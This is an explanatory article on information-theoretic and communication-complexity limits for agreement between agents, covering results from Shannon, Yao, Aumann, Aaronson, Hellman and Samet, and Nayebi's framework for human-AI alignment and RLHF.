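# How much communication alignment between agents requires: information-theoretic limits

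## What does it mean for communication to have a minimum?

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how much information separate parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds only part of the input. An upper bound is an amount of communication that some known method achieves, while a lower bound is an amount that no method in a stated class can go below. Researchers have applied this kind of reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. A person knows things about their own values that an AI system doesn't, and the system may have information the person lacks, so they must communicate before they can agree, share a goal or act together. A theorem on the least communication required would set a minimum for every alignment method that works by communication, whether people supply ratings, instructions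 or conversation.

### Bits and counting

The unit of measurement, the bit, comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treats a message as a selection from a set of possible messages and sets aside its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays, which have 2^N joint positions, store N bits. A teleprinter with 32 symbols sends 5 bits per symbol, because 2^5 = 32.

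A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of bits needed. Suppose Alice has one of K possibilities in mind and Bob must learn which. If she sends b bits, Bob can receive at most 2^b different sequences, and each sequence leads him to one answer. When 2^b is smaller than K, no sequence leads to at least one of the possibilities, and Bob will get that one wrong. So b must be at least log₂ K, which is 3 bits for 8 possibilities and 20 bits for about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). This bound applies however Alice encodes her choice.

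When some possibilities are likelier than others, Alice can save bits on average by giving the common ones short codes, as telegraphers did when they gave the letter E a single dot. Entropy measures how far such savings can go. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

and no code uses fewer bits than this on average. One of Shannon's artificial sources emits the letters A to E with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Its entropy is about 2.12 bits, against 2.32 (that is, log₂ 5) if all five letters were equally likely. Bob can get close by asking first whether the letter is C or D. If it is, one more question settles the matter; if not, he asks whether it is A, and only B and E require a third question. He asks 2.2 questions on average, though in the worst case he still asks three.

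Most real exchanges tolerate some error, and Fano's inequality extends the counting argument to them. To be right most of the time, Bob must receive nearly as much information as he lacked at the start. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain this through the uncertainty that remains after Bob guesses. Learning whether the guess is right takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, finding the correct answer among the other K − 1 possibilities takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. So with K equally likely possibilities and a permitted error probability δ, Bob needs at least (1 − δ) log₂ K − 1 yes-or-no answers. For K = 2^20 and a 10% chance of error, he needs at least 17 answers, compared with 20 when no error is allowed.

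Accepting a close guess can reduce the minimum much further. If each of Bob's guesses is close enough to at most L of the K possibilities, the same inequality holds with K/L in place of K. In the example, setting L to 1,024, a tenth of one per cent of the range, reduces the minimum from 17 answers to 8.

### Are these two strings the same?

So far Alice has known everything and Bob nothing. The field still uses the model from Yao's 1979 paper *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*, in which two people each hold a number that the other cannot see. They take turns sending each other bits until they can work out some yes-or-no function of both numbers, and the goal is to find the smallest number of bits that any procedure needs.

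*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) defines a protocol as a rule, fixed in advance, for who sends what and when the exchange stops. What an agent sends may depend only on its own input and the messages so far. A protocol is measured by the largest number of bits it uses on any input, and the communication complexity of a problem is the smallest such number among protocols that solve it. Alice and Bob cooperate fully and can compute anything instantly, so only the bits they send count. Lower bounds proved for such ideal agents also apply to slower ones, but upper bounds may not, since a protocol that uses few bits may be infeasible to compute.

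The standard first example is equality. Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and want to know whether the strings are identical. Alice can send her whole string and Bob can reply with a one-bit answer, for n + 1 bits in all. No deterministic protocol can guarantee a correct answer with fewer bits, however many messages Alice and Bob exchange.

If Alice and Bob must always answer correctly, they need at least n bits of communication to decide whether their n-bit strings match. There are 2^n cases in which the strings match, one for each string. A protocol that never uses more than n − 1 bits has at most 2^(n−1) possible transcripts, so two matching cases must share one. Suppose both agents hold x in the first case and y in the second. If Alice instead holds x while Bob holds y, Alice sends the same messages as in the first case and Bob sends the same messages as in the second. This produces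 the shared transcript, so they wrongly conclude that their strings are equal. Counting the unequal pairs as well raises the minimum to exactly n + 1 bits.

With shared randomness, meaning random bits that both agents can see without communicating, the number of bits they need to send for a given error rate no longer depends on the length of their strings. The agents read off a random n-bit string. Each looks at their own string in the positions where the random one has a 1 and notes whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. Alice sends that single bit, and Bob compares it with his own. Identical strings always pass. If the strings differ at some position, the random bit there determines whether the two results match, whatever the other random bits are, so unequal strings pass exactly half the time. Two such tests leave a 25% chance of missing a difference, and twenty leave a chance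 of less than one in a million.

The agents can do nearly as well without shared randomness. *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (Nikishkin, 2012) describes a protocol in which Alice reads her string as a large number, picks a random prime from a long list, and sends the prime and the remainder when her number is divided by it. Two different n-bit numbers can leave the same remainder for at most n primes, so an accidental match is rare if the list is long enough. For strings of a million bits and an error of one in a million, she must choose among the first trillion primes, and the prime and the remainder take about 45 bits each.

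Averaging over inputs can also reduce the number of bits needed. If the two strings are random and independent of each other, Alice can send her bits one at a time, with Bob replying whether each matches his, until they find a mismatch. On average they compare two positions, using two bits for each, and they never make a mistake. On identical strings the same protocol uses 2n bits, about twice as many as sending the whole string.

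| What Alice and Bob must achieve, for strings of a million bits | Bits exchanged |
|---|---|
| Never err, whatever the strings | 1,000,001 |
| Err at most once in a million on any pair, with private randomness | about 90 |
| Err at most once in a million on any pair, with shared randomness | 21 |
| Never err, counting the average cost over random strings | under 4 |

Only the top figure is a proven minimum; the others are how many bits known protocols use. All four figures are for the same task, yet the largest is more than 250,000 times the smallest. The claim that testing equality "requires a million bits" is a theorem about agents who must never err on any input, and it is false for agents who can tolerate one error in a million.

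The gap between exact and approximate answers is just as wide. To find with certainty the exact share of positions in which their strings differ, Alice and Bob must at least learn whether that share is zero, which again takes n bits or more. If they accept an estimate that is within five percentage points with 95% confidence, Alice can send just her bits at about 740 positions chosen by shared randomness, however long the strings are.

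### Growth rates, and messages against bits

Theorists usually state how fast a cost grows rather than its exact value. For large n, a cost that is O(n) stays below some fixed multiple of n, and one that is Ω(n) stays above some fixed positive multiple of n. The cost of solving Equality with certainty is both. The notation leaves out the multiple, so n/1000 and 1000n count as the same growth rate. An Ω(n) bound therefore shows that the cost must rise with n, but calculating a minimum for a particular n requires knowing the multiple.

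The class of protocols matters as much as the rate. Roughgarden gives an example in which Alice and Bob both know a network of n points, some of them joined by lines. Alice holds a set of points that are all joined to each other, and Bob holds a set in which no two points are joined. Two such sets can share at most one point, and the agents want to know whether they do. If only Alice may send, and only once, she needs Ω(n) bits. If the two take turns, this bound no longer applies and O(log² n) bits are enough, because naming a point takes about log₂ n bits and each round lets them discard at least half of the remaining points. For a million points, they need fewer than a thousand bits.

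The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) define a message as one or more bits, so Alice can let Bob find out whether their strings are equal by sending him her whole string in one message. A guarantee that agents will agree after ten messages therefore doesn't limit the number of bits they exchange, especially if a message may contain a probability to unlimited precision. But a protocol that needs at least ten messages also needs at least ten bits, because each message contains at least one.

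### What each agent knows

Agreement theorems concern agents who assign probabilities. Suppose a boiler has four pressure levels, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob both start by giving each level a probability of 1/4. These starting probabilities are their priors, and because they are the same, Alice and Bob have a common prior. Alice's gauge shows only whether the pressure is in the lower or upper half of the range. Bob's shows "lowest", "middle" or "highest". An agent's knowledge partition groups together the levels that the agent cannot tell apart. Alice's partition is {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's is {1}, {2, 3} and {4}.

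Suppose the true level is 1. Alice rules out levels 3 and 4 and spreads her probability over the remaining levels, so her updated probability, or posterior, for level 1 is 1/2. Bob's posterior for level 1 is 1.

Alice and Bob both know that the pressure is below 4, so this fact is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls mutual knowledge. Alice also knows that Bob knows it, since his gauge would rule out level 4 whether the true level were 1 or 2. But she does not know that Bob knows that she knows it. From what Alice can tell, the level could be 2. At level 2, Bob would think level 3 possible, and at level 3 Alice could not rule out 4.

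A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. There is a finite test for this, often credited to the game theorist Robert Aumann, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Morris Friedell published one earlier. The test is to merge overlapping groups from both partitions until none overlap. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every state in the merged block that contains the true state. In the boiler example, the overlaps join all four levels into one block, so "below 4" fails the test. If an engineer then tells Alice and Bob together that the pressure is below 4, level 4 is ruled out, the block shrinks to {1, 2, 3}, and the fact passes. Alice and Bob learn nothing new about the boiler, only about each other's knowledge. Aumann proved that if agents share a prior and their posteriors for an event are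 common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal.

### Three things called alignment

Writers on this subject use "alignment" for three different relations between agents, and each has its own bounds.

Agents can agree in belief about a value, such as how good an outcome would be or how likely a plan is to succeed. The usual standard is (ε, δ)-agreement, which requires their estimates to differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Two agents can meet this standard even if both of their estimates are wrong.

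Agents can agree on the facts without sharing a goal. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Both would do better if each helped with the other's harvest, and they agree about every relevant fact, including what each stands to gain. The farmer whose corn ripens later still refuses to help, because she knows her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his own crop is in. More talk about the facts would not change her mind. But if one agent is willing to adopt the other's goal, whatever it is, the counting argument applies, and identifying one of K equally likely goals takes log₂ K bits.

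Agents who share beliefs and a goal may still fail to coordinate their actions. The economist Thomas Schelling's example is a married couple who lose each other in a department store. In a version with four floors, Liz and Robert both want to meet, but they will miss each other unless they go to the same floor. Two bits are enough to name a floor. But if messages sometimes get lost, Liz cannot be sure that Robert received hers, and if he replies, he cannot be sure that she received his reply.

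## How much must agents with the same starting beliefs say to agree?

When agents share a prior, any difference between their posteriors must come from a difference in evidence. Aumann (1976) built on this in *Agreeing to Disagree*. He proved his theorem in only a few lines and called it "mathematically trivial" once the right framework is in place.

The proof uses the merged block of states from the test for common knowledge. Alice's groups fill this block exactly, and so do Bob's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives some event a probability of 70%. A fact that is common knowledge holds everywhere in the block, so her probability is 70% in each of her groups there. The event therefore has a 70% chance in the whole block. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability also equals the event's chance in the whole block. Since Alice and Bob share a prior, they calculate the same chance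 for the block, so their probabilities are equal.

Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough for two agents to agree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which here are the boiler's four pressure levels. Alice's gauge still shows whether the pressure is in the lower or upper half of the range, but Bob now has only a warning light that comes on at level 4. They want to know whether the pressure is at either end of the range, meaning level 1 or level 4. Suppose it is at level 1. Alice's probability is then 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3 because his light is off. Bob knows Alice's probability because it would be 1/2 at any level. Alice knows Bob's because his light is off at both levels she thinks possible. They still disagree. Bob isn't sure that Alice knows his probability, because he can't rule out level 3, where she wouldn't know whether his light was on.

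### Talking until the numbers match

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that Alice and Bob can remove such doubts by taking turns announcing their posteriors and updating after each announcement. If their partitions are finite, they are sure to end with the same posterior. In the boiler example, they need four announcements.

| Speaker | Probability announced | What the listener can infer |
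|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/2 | Nothing, because she would announce 1/2 at any level |
| Bob | 1/3 | The level is not 4, where his light would be on |
| Alice | 1/2 | The level is not 3, where she would now announce 0 |
| Bob | 1/2 | They agree |

Alice announces the same probability twice, but Bob learns something only from the second announcement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two agents can repeat conflicting probabilities for any number of steps before they agree. Suppose the boiler has nine pressure levels. Alice's gauge distinguishes levels 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, Bob's distinguishes levels 1–4, 5–8 and 9, and they take turns announcing the probability that the level is 1, 5 or 9. If the level is 1, Alice announces 1/3 three times and Bob announces 1/4 twice before changing to 1/3. The repeated announcements let them rule out level 9, then 7 and 8, then 5 and 6, and finally 4.

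Aumann's illustration uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Alice tosses it once and gets heads, so she gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. Bob tosses it once, gets tails, and says 1/3. If each knows that the other made one toss, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, Alice's 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four, and they may have to keep talking.

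Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that when agents announce exact probabilities, a single step almost always brings them to the posterior they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Different evidence usually leads to a slightly different probability, so the listener can work backwards from the exact figure to the evidence. But a figure that precise may take as many bits to send as the evidence itself.

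### A limit that does not depend on how much the agents know

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proved that two honest, rational agents with the same starting beliefs don't need an extremely long conversation to agree, however much evidence they hold. Aaronson had suspected that the need for such conversations might explain why honest, rational people disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob want to estimate some quantity between 0 and 1 and take turns announcing their current expectations of it. They reach (ε, δ)-agreement, meaning their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For estimates within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, both ε and δ are 0.1, and the limit is 1,000 messages.

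The proof tracks the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all possible states. Suppose Alice would announce 0.6 in a certain set of states. Bob combines her figure with his own evidence, so his new estimate may vary within that set. But his estimates must average 0.6 across it, because he and Alice are averaging the same quantity over the same states with the same prior. If he says 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half, his squared estimates average 0.37, compared with 0.36 for Alice. The increase of 0.01 equals the average squared gap between his estimates and hers.

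So as long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1 because the estimates never do. With ε = δ = 0.1, each message adds more than 0.001, so the agents must stop disagreeing this much within 1,000 messages. In the four-level boiler example, the average square rises from 1/4 to 1/3 and then to 3/8, where it stays once the agents agree.

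The limit can be divided by four. If the quantity has an average value of m, the average square starts at m² or higher and can't exceed m. It can therefore rise by at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4, so 250 messages are enough.

Aaronson credits the economist Robin Hanson with the fact about averages behind the proof, and uses it to draw a contrast with ordinary arguments. Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives it 90%. She should then expect Bob to move to 90% on average, rather than stop short of it. He may end at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

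Agreement takes so little communication because Alice's and Bob's estimates need only match each other. If each holds an n-bit string, they must exchange on the order of n bits to approximate a randomly chosen function of both strings to within 0.1. The number of bits they need just to make their estimates of it agree doesn't depend on n.

Aaronson's guarantee is also an average over the shared prior. Before talking, Alice and Bob expect to agree with probability 1 − δ, but they may talk for much longer if the true state is one that both thought very unlikely. He conjectured that in some problems, agents who must come within ε of each other in every state need a number of bits proportional to n. For exact agreement in every state, the worst case is 2n bits, where the agents tell each other everything.

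### From messages to bits

The 1,000 messages may contain exact real numbers, so Aaronson also designed a version with short messages. Alice and Bob imagine a listener, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own, so both can calculate his estimate at any point. Alice sends "high" if her own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn. Each message takes two bits, and the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²).

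The multiple is large, however. Aaronson's proof gives 3,072/(δε²) messages, though he did not try to reduce the constant. At ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 3 million messages, or 6 million bits. Agents who each hold less than about 3 million bits of evidence could guarantee agreement with fewer bits by sending each other all their evidence.

To prove a lower bound, Aaronson gives Alice and Bob each a random whole number and asks them to estimate the average of the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Unless each tells the other roughly what their number is, their estimates will usually be too far apart. Each must send at least log₂((1 − δ)/ε) − 2 bits. At ε = δ = 0.1, that means at least two bits each, or four in total. The worst case therefore requires between four and 6 million bits. Aaronson left open whether any problem requires a number of bits that grows as fast as 1/ε.

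Aaronson found a problem in which announcing expectations in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages. Alice and Bob each hold a row of random plus and minus signs, and the quantity they are estimating is a sum of small terms, each depending on one of her signs and a neighbouring one of his. Alice's announcement reveals one of her signs. This settles their current disagreement but lets Bob calculate a new term that she can't, so their expectations are 2ε apart again. Bob's reply then reveals one of his signs, which lets Alice calculate a term that he can't. Aaronson reports that another protocol solves this problem with two short messages. Each agent sends several signs at once, adding more random noise to each successive sign. A problem that takes many messages under one protocol therefore doesn't show that agreement itself requires many.

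The result extends to N agents who can talk only to their neighbours in a network. If d is the largest number of steps between any two agents, then on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for each pair to reach (ε, δ)-agreement. Announcements repeatedly travel outward from one agent to all the others and then back. For 100 agents with ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 400,000 messages if everyone talks through one central agent and nearly a billion if the agents form a line, up to a constant factor. Each pair may still have a 10% chance of failing to agree. To have a 90% chance that all pairs agree at once, the agents can replace δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by 10,000.

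These results changed Aaronson's mind about the causes of disagreement, and he came to blame the assumption of a common prior.

### Agents who cannot do the calculation

An ideal Bayesian must average over every state it considers possible. If describing a state takes 10,000 bits, there may be 2^10,000 states. Hanson called an agent that would like to reason this way but lacks the computing power a "Bayesian wannabe". In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), he considered two such agents who agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency conditions. They can agree to disagree about the world only if they also agree to disagree about an average error. That average does not depend on which state is true, so neither agent's private evidence about the world can be the underlying source of their disagreement.

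Hanson's theorem limits what wannabes can disagree about but, as Aaronson points out, gives them no protocol for reaching agreement. Agreement alone is also not a sensible goal, because two agents who ignore their evidence and answer 1/3 to every question agree without exchanging a message. Aaronson therefore requires bounded agents to produce a conversation that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees their evidence and every message, can hardly distinguish from one between ideal Bayesians.

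Aaronson assumed that the agents can calculate the quantity of interest for any given state, and that they can draw random samples from the states that either of them would consider possible at the start. Sampling gives Alice only an approximate expectation, and if her true expectation is very close to the threshold between two messages, a tiny error makes her send the wrong one. He solved this by having even ideal agents add a little random noise to their messages. The noise hides small errors, and the agents still agree within 2/(δε²) messages.

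Before talking to Bob, Alice samples states that fit her evidence. For each sampled state, she samples states that Bob would consider possible if it were the true one, and for each of those, states that she would consider possible. She continues this way, with one layer for every message in the planned conversation. As messages arrive, she gives more weight to the samples that fit them.

The amount of computation does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). At ε = δ = 1/2, an extremely loose standard, Aaronson's bound is more than 2^36,864 sampling and evaluation steps, which has about 11,000 digits. At ε = δ = 0.1, his formula gives a number with roughly 30 billion digits. He acknowledged that the procedure is impractical and conjectured that the exponent could fall to 1/(δε²). Even if each unit of that exponent only doubled the work, the number of steps at ε = δ = 0.1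 would have 302 digits. Agents who can use earlier messages to guide how they sample states could do much better, and Aaronson thought real agents could do this to some extent. For agents who can't, exchanging a few thousand messages can require more computation than any physical agent could perform.

### When agreement is worth having

Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin toss and want to know whether the two results differ. Each gives this a probability of 1/2, and hearing the other say 1/2 doesn't change either estimate. They agree from the start, although they would both know the answer if each sent the other one bit. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted that agents can agree on a posterior that differs from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

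They also showed that such cases are rare, but this does little to help agents who settle for approximate agreement. Suppose Bob's coin has a 50.1% chance of heads. Alice's probability that the results differ is then 0.499 if she saw heads and 0.501 if she saw tails. If she announces it exactly, Bob learns her result and knows whether the two differ. But if they only need their probabilities to be within 0.1 of each other, they have no reason to talk, because their probabilities are already that close.

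Rafael Frongillo, Eric Neyman and Bo Waggoner identified a condition under which agents who agree are also accurate, and Neyman covers it in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). The condition, called rectangle substitutes, requires that whatever the agents have revealed so far, each agent's evidence improves an estimate at least as much without the other's evidence as with it. Two thermometers in the same room can satisfy the condition, since a reading from one makes the other less useful. The coin tosses violate it, because neither result helps on its own but the two together determine the answer.

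Under this condition, Neyman shows that agents who agree to within ε are accurate to within 10ε^(1/3), where accuracy is the average squared distance from the estimate they would reach with all the evidence. When ε is 0.001, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing for quantities between 0 and 1. To guarantee an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of about 0.1, the agents must run Aaronson's protocol with ε set to one in a billion. Reaching an average squared error of δ this way takes on the order of 1/δ³ bits, but a different protocol can do it with a number of bits proportional to log(1/δ).

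### Calibration instead of Bayesian reasoning

Ideal Bayesians need impossible amounts of computation, and real agents rarely have a correct prior, let alone a shared one. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) recovers Aaronson's rate without assuming ideal Bayesians or a shared, correct prior. In its main example, a doctor and a machine-learning model make predictions about a long series of patients. The model has learned from far more cases than the doctor has seen, while the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two take turns stating their predictions until the predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

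A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that complications follow in 70% of the cases where it gives them a 70% chance. Collina and colleagues require a stronger property, conversation calibration. Among all the cases in which, at a given round, the model said 70% just after the doctor said 40%, complications must follow in 70%. The same must hold for every other pair of predictions, and for the doctor's predictions when the doctor responds to the model. An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior would meet this condition and many others, because its predictions would be right on average given the whole conversation, not only the last two statements.

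If both parties are conversation-calibrated and the series is long enough, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. The argument resembles Aaronson's. When the model's new predictions differ from the doctor's last ones, calibration ensures that the model's average squared error is lower than the doctor's by exactly the average squared difference between their predictions. The error can't fall below zero, so large differences must eventually stop. This also means that the parties become more accurate as they talk, and that they improve more in longer conversations.

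When a patient has many possible outcomes, the two parties can instead exchange recommended actions, such as which test to order. They agree when each rates the other's recommendation within ε of the best available action, on a usefulness scale from 0 to 1. Collina and colleagues also translated their results back to a single conversation between two Bayesians with a common prior, where δ is again a probability.

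| What the parties exchange | Limit on rounds or messages | Limit at ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of one quantity, calibrated parties | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Predictions of d quantities, calibrated parties | d/(ε²δ) | 50,000 for d = 50 |
| Recommended actions, calibrated parties | 1/(εδ) | 100 |
| Predictions of d quantities, two Bayesians | 3d/(ε²δ) | 150,000 for d = 50 |
| Recommended actions, two Bayesians | 3/(2εδ) + 1 | 151 |

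The limits for actions are lower because each unresolved disagreement increases usefulness in proportion to ε, whereas a disagreement over a number reduces the squared error only in proportion to ε². The limits for actions also don't depend on the number of possible outcomes, although more outcomes require a longer series of cases.

Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that meets its half of the calibration requirement, whoever it talks to. No algorithm can do the same for the doctor, and whether real doctors come close is an empirical question. The method requires the outcome after each conversation, so it can't enforce calibration on questions whose answers are never learned. But neither party needs a prior, whereas the theorems in Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) concern agents whose priors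 differ. With more than two parties, it is enough for one party to be calibrated with each of the others, and each of them with it. No party then has to speak more often than in a two-party conversation.

Calibrated parties can still agree on an uninformative prediction. In the coin-toss problem, both can say 1/2 every time and be perfectly calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a stricter requirement. Across the cases where Bob gave a particular figure and Alice replied with a particular prediction, she must be at least as accurate as any model from a chosen class that uses only her data. Bob must meet the same standard with his data.

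They then compare the outcome with a class of joint models that use both parties' data. Their theorem assumes that whenever some joint model predicts better than a constant guess, some model that uses only Alice's data or only Bob's also does, if only slightly. Under this assumption, the parties reach predictions that are, over the whole series, at least as accurate as those of the best joint model in the class. Because the parties exchange only predictions of limited precision, the communication does not grow with the amount of data used to make them.

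For two Bayesians with a common prior, the theorem guarantees that when they agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined data. This holds for every prior, while Neyman's result sets a higher benchmark but needs the prior to satisfy the substitutes condition. In the coin-toss problem, no linear function of the two results does better than always guessing 1/2, so the agents meet the lower benchmark even though they learn nothing.

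*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that seeking agreement can be a poor way to reach decisions. In its setting, several agents each observe part of a situation and talk, and then another agent chooses an action. The reward depends on the action and on everything the agents observed. A natural approach is for the agents to keep announcing which action they expect to be best until they agree. However, this may take an arbitrarily large number of bits even in games with low communication complexity, and the reward from agreement decays exponentially as the communication complexity rises. In some of these games, a protocol designed for the decision therefore works better than one designed to make the agents agree.

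## What changes when their starting beliefs differ?

Aaronson's limit of 1,000 messages depends on a common prior, and there is little reason to expect a person and an AI system to share one. The person's starting beliefs come from inheritance and experience, while the system's come from its training data and training methods. *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (Hanson, 2006) examines what Bayesians with different priors must believe about where those priors came from. To be consistent, Alice must think that her own prior would have been different only if the events in question had been more or less likely, and that variations in Bob's prior are unrelated to how likely those events are. Bob must believe the reverse. Bayesians who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must therefore have the same priors. A person and an AI could consistently keep different priors only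 if each believed that its own prior depended on how likely the events were and that the other's did not.

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, the first version of his paper on agreement, Nayebi (2025) considers a common prior unlikely even between two people. He suggests that AI systems trained largely on human writing may start close to people on average, but he gives no measurement. Some earlier theories of alignment assume a common prior. One is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works with a person while learning what the person wants, and the starting state is drawn from a distribution they share.

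### Measuring the distance between priors

Ziv Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* (2013) defined prior distance to measure how far agents are from a common prior. For two agents with no evidence yet, it is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each state, divided by the number of agents. Nayebi's prior distance ν is the same sum without the division, so it is twice Hellman's figure.

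In Hellman's example there are eight states. Alice gives a probability of 1/9 to each of the first six and 1/6 to each of the last two. Bob gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. The differences between their probabilities add up to 7/18, so ν is about 0.39, and Hellman's distance is 7/36, or about 0.19. Hellman proved that if two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities can differ by at most this distance. Alice gives the first four states a total probability of 4/9 and Bob gives them 1/4, a gap of 7/36, which is the maximum allowed. When the distance is zero, the result reduces to Aumann's theorem.

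The distance between two agents' priors also limits betting. If Hellman's distance is below one in a billion, it cannot be common knowledge that both agents expect to gain more than a few pennies from a bet, unless billions of dollars are at stake in some states.

Suppose Alice now learns whether the true state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and Bob learns whether it is in the first four or the last four. Each of them regards the states within each of their own groups as equally likely. Two agents who started with a probability of 1/8 for every state would now have the same posteriors. The prior distance has therefore fallen to zero, although neither Alice nor Bob ever held that prior. Hellman's measure is based on every prior that could have produced the agents' current posteriors, not only the ones they started with. He showed that the distance never increases as agents learn more.

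### When the evidence guarantees a common prior

In that example, a common prior exists because of the particular numbers Alice and Bob started with. Hellman and Dov Samet's *How Common Are Common Priors?* (2012) gives a condition that guarantees a common prior whatever numbers the agents start with. As Nayebi restates it, the condition is that the agents' partitions contain (N − 1)D + C groups in total, where N is the number of agents, D is the number of states, and C is the number of merged blocks in the test for common knowledge.

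The boiler meets this condition with Bob's first gauge, which leaves only levels 2 and 3 indistinguishable. Bob's three groups and Alice's two add up to the required five, which is four levels plus the one merged block they form. Suppose Alice thinks level 1 is three times as likely as level 2, and level 4 four times as likely as level 3, while Bob thinks levels 2 and 3 are equally likely. Probabilities of 3/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 4/9 for levels 1 to 4 fit all three opinions. Some prior would fit any other opinions they had about these pairs, because each opinion concerns a different pair of levels.

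If Bob has only the warning light that comes on at level 4, his groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the total falls to four. Alice and Bob now both have a view of how likely level 1 is relative to level 2. If she thinks level 1 is three times as likely and he thinks the two are equally likely, no single prior fits both views. The condition therefore rules out any two states that neither agent can tell apart. When it holds, the agents' combined evidence identifies the true state exactly.

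### Several objectives and several agents

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* applies these ideas to a group of N agents, some human and some AI, with M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. An objective may depend on up to D states, and each agent has its own prior and knowledge partition for each objective. The agents reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective f and every pair of agents i and k,

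Pr(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects, given its own prior and everything it has learned. The tolerances ε and δ may differ from one objective to another.

All the agents use the same scores, so they can disagree only about which state they are in. Agreement here means agreement in belief, not on a goal. Nayebi assumes each objective is something the human already prefers, but does not require that anyone can write it down.

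Nayebi maps the framework onto reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. The agents are human raters and AI systems, and the objectives might be helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. A state is a prompt and the model's response, including any tool use, so each rare hazard adds to D. The messages are choices between two outputs, ratings and safety flags. Agreement corresponds to a reward model (the component that scores outputs during training) that is consistent with the raters. The match is loose because every agent in the framework revises its estimates as messages arrive, whereas raters usually send their judgments without receiving the model's estimates.

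The framework drops the common prior but makes other strong assumptions. The agents' partitions are common knowledge. This is demanding for an AI working with a person, because the AI must know which situations the person could tell apart. The agents also report their expectations honestly, and their messages arrive without errors. Each agent updates by Bayes' rule from its own prior, with unlimited computing power, and can reach every other agent through the network. Nayebi defends the model as a best case, arguing that real conditions can only make agreement harder.

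### The algorithm and its limit

For each objective, the agents follow three steps:

1. They announce their current expectations around the network, and each listener rules out the states in which it would have heard something different.
2. They check whether a single prior could have produced everyone's current posteriors. Nayebi does this with linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions.
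3. If no such prior exists, they return to the first step. If one does, they adopt it and follow Aaronson's procedure until their estimates are close enough.

Adopting the constructed common prior doesn't change anyone's current estimates, but it changes what the probability 1 − δ means, because Aaronson's guarantee averages over that prior. In the boiler example, the constructed prior gives the lower half of the range a probability of 4/9, even if Alice began 99% sure that the pressure was there. A guarantee that agents agree 90% of the time under the constructed prior may therefore be weaker under the agents' own priors.

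To bound the number of messages, Nayebi first counts refinements, which occur when a message lets an agent split one of its groups. A partition of D states has at most D groups, so N agents have at most ND groups in total. Each refinement adds at least one group, so O(ND) refinements are enough to meet Hellman and Samet's condition. Nayebi's Lemma 1 states that as long as the agents disagree, at least one refinement occurs in every O(N) messages, the number needed for information to travel around a ring of N agents. Multiplying these two bounds gives O(N²D) messages to reach a common prior.

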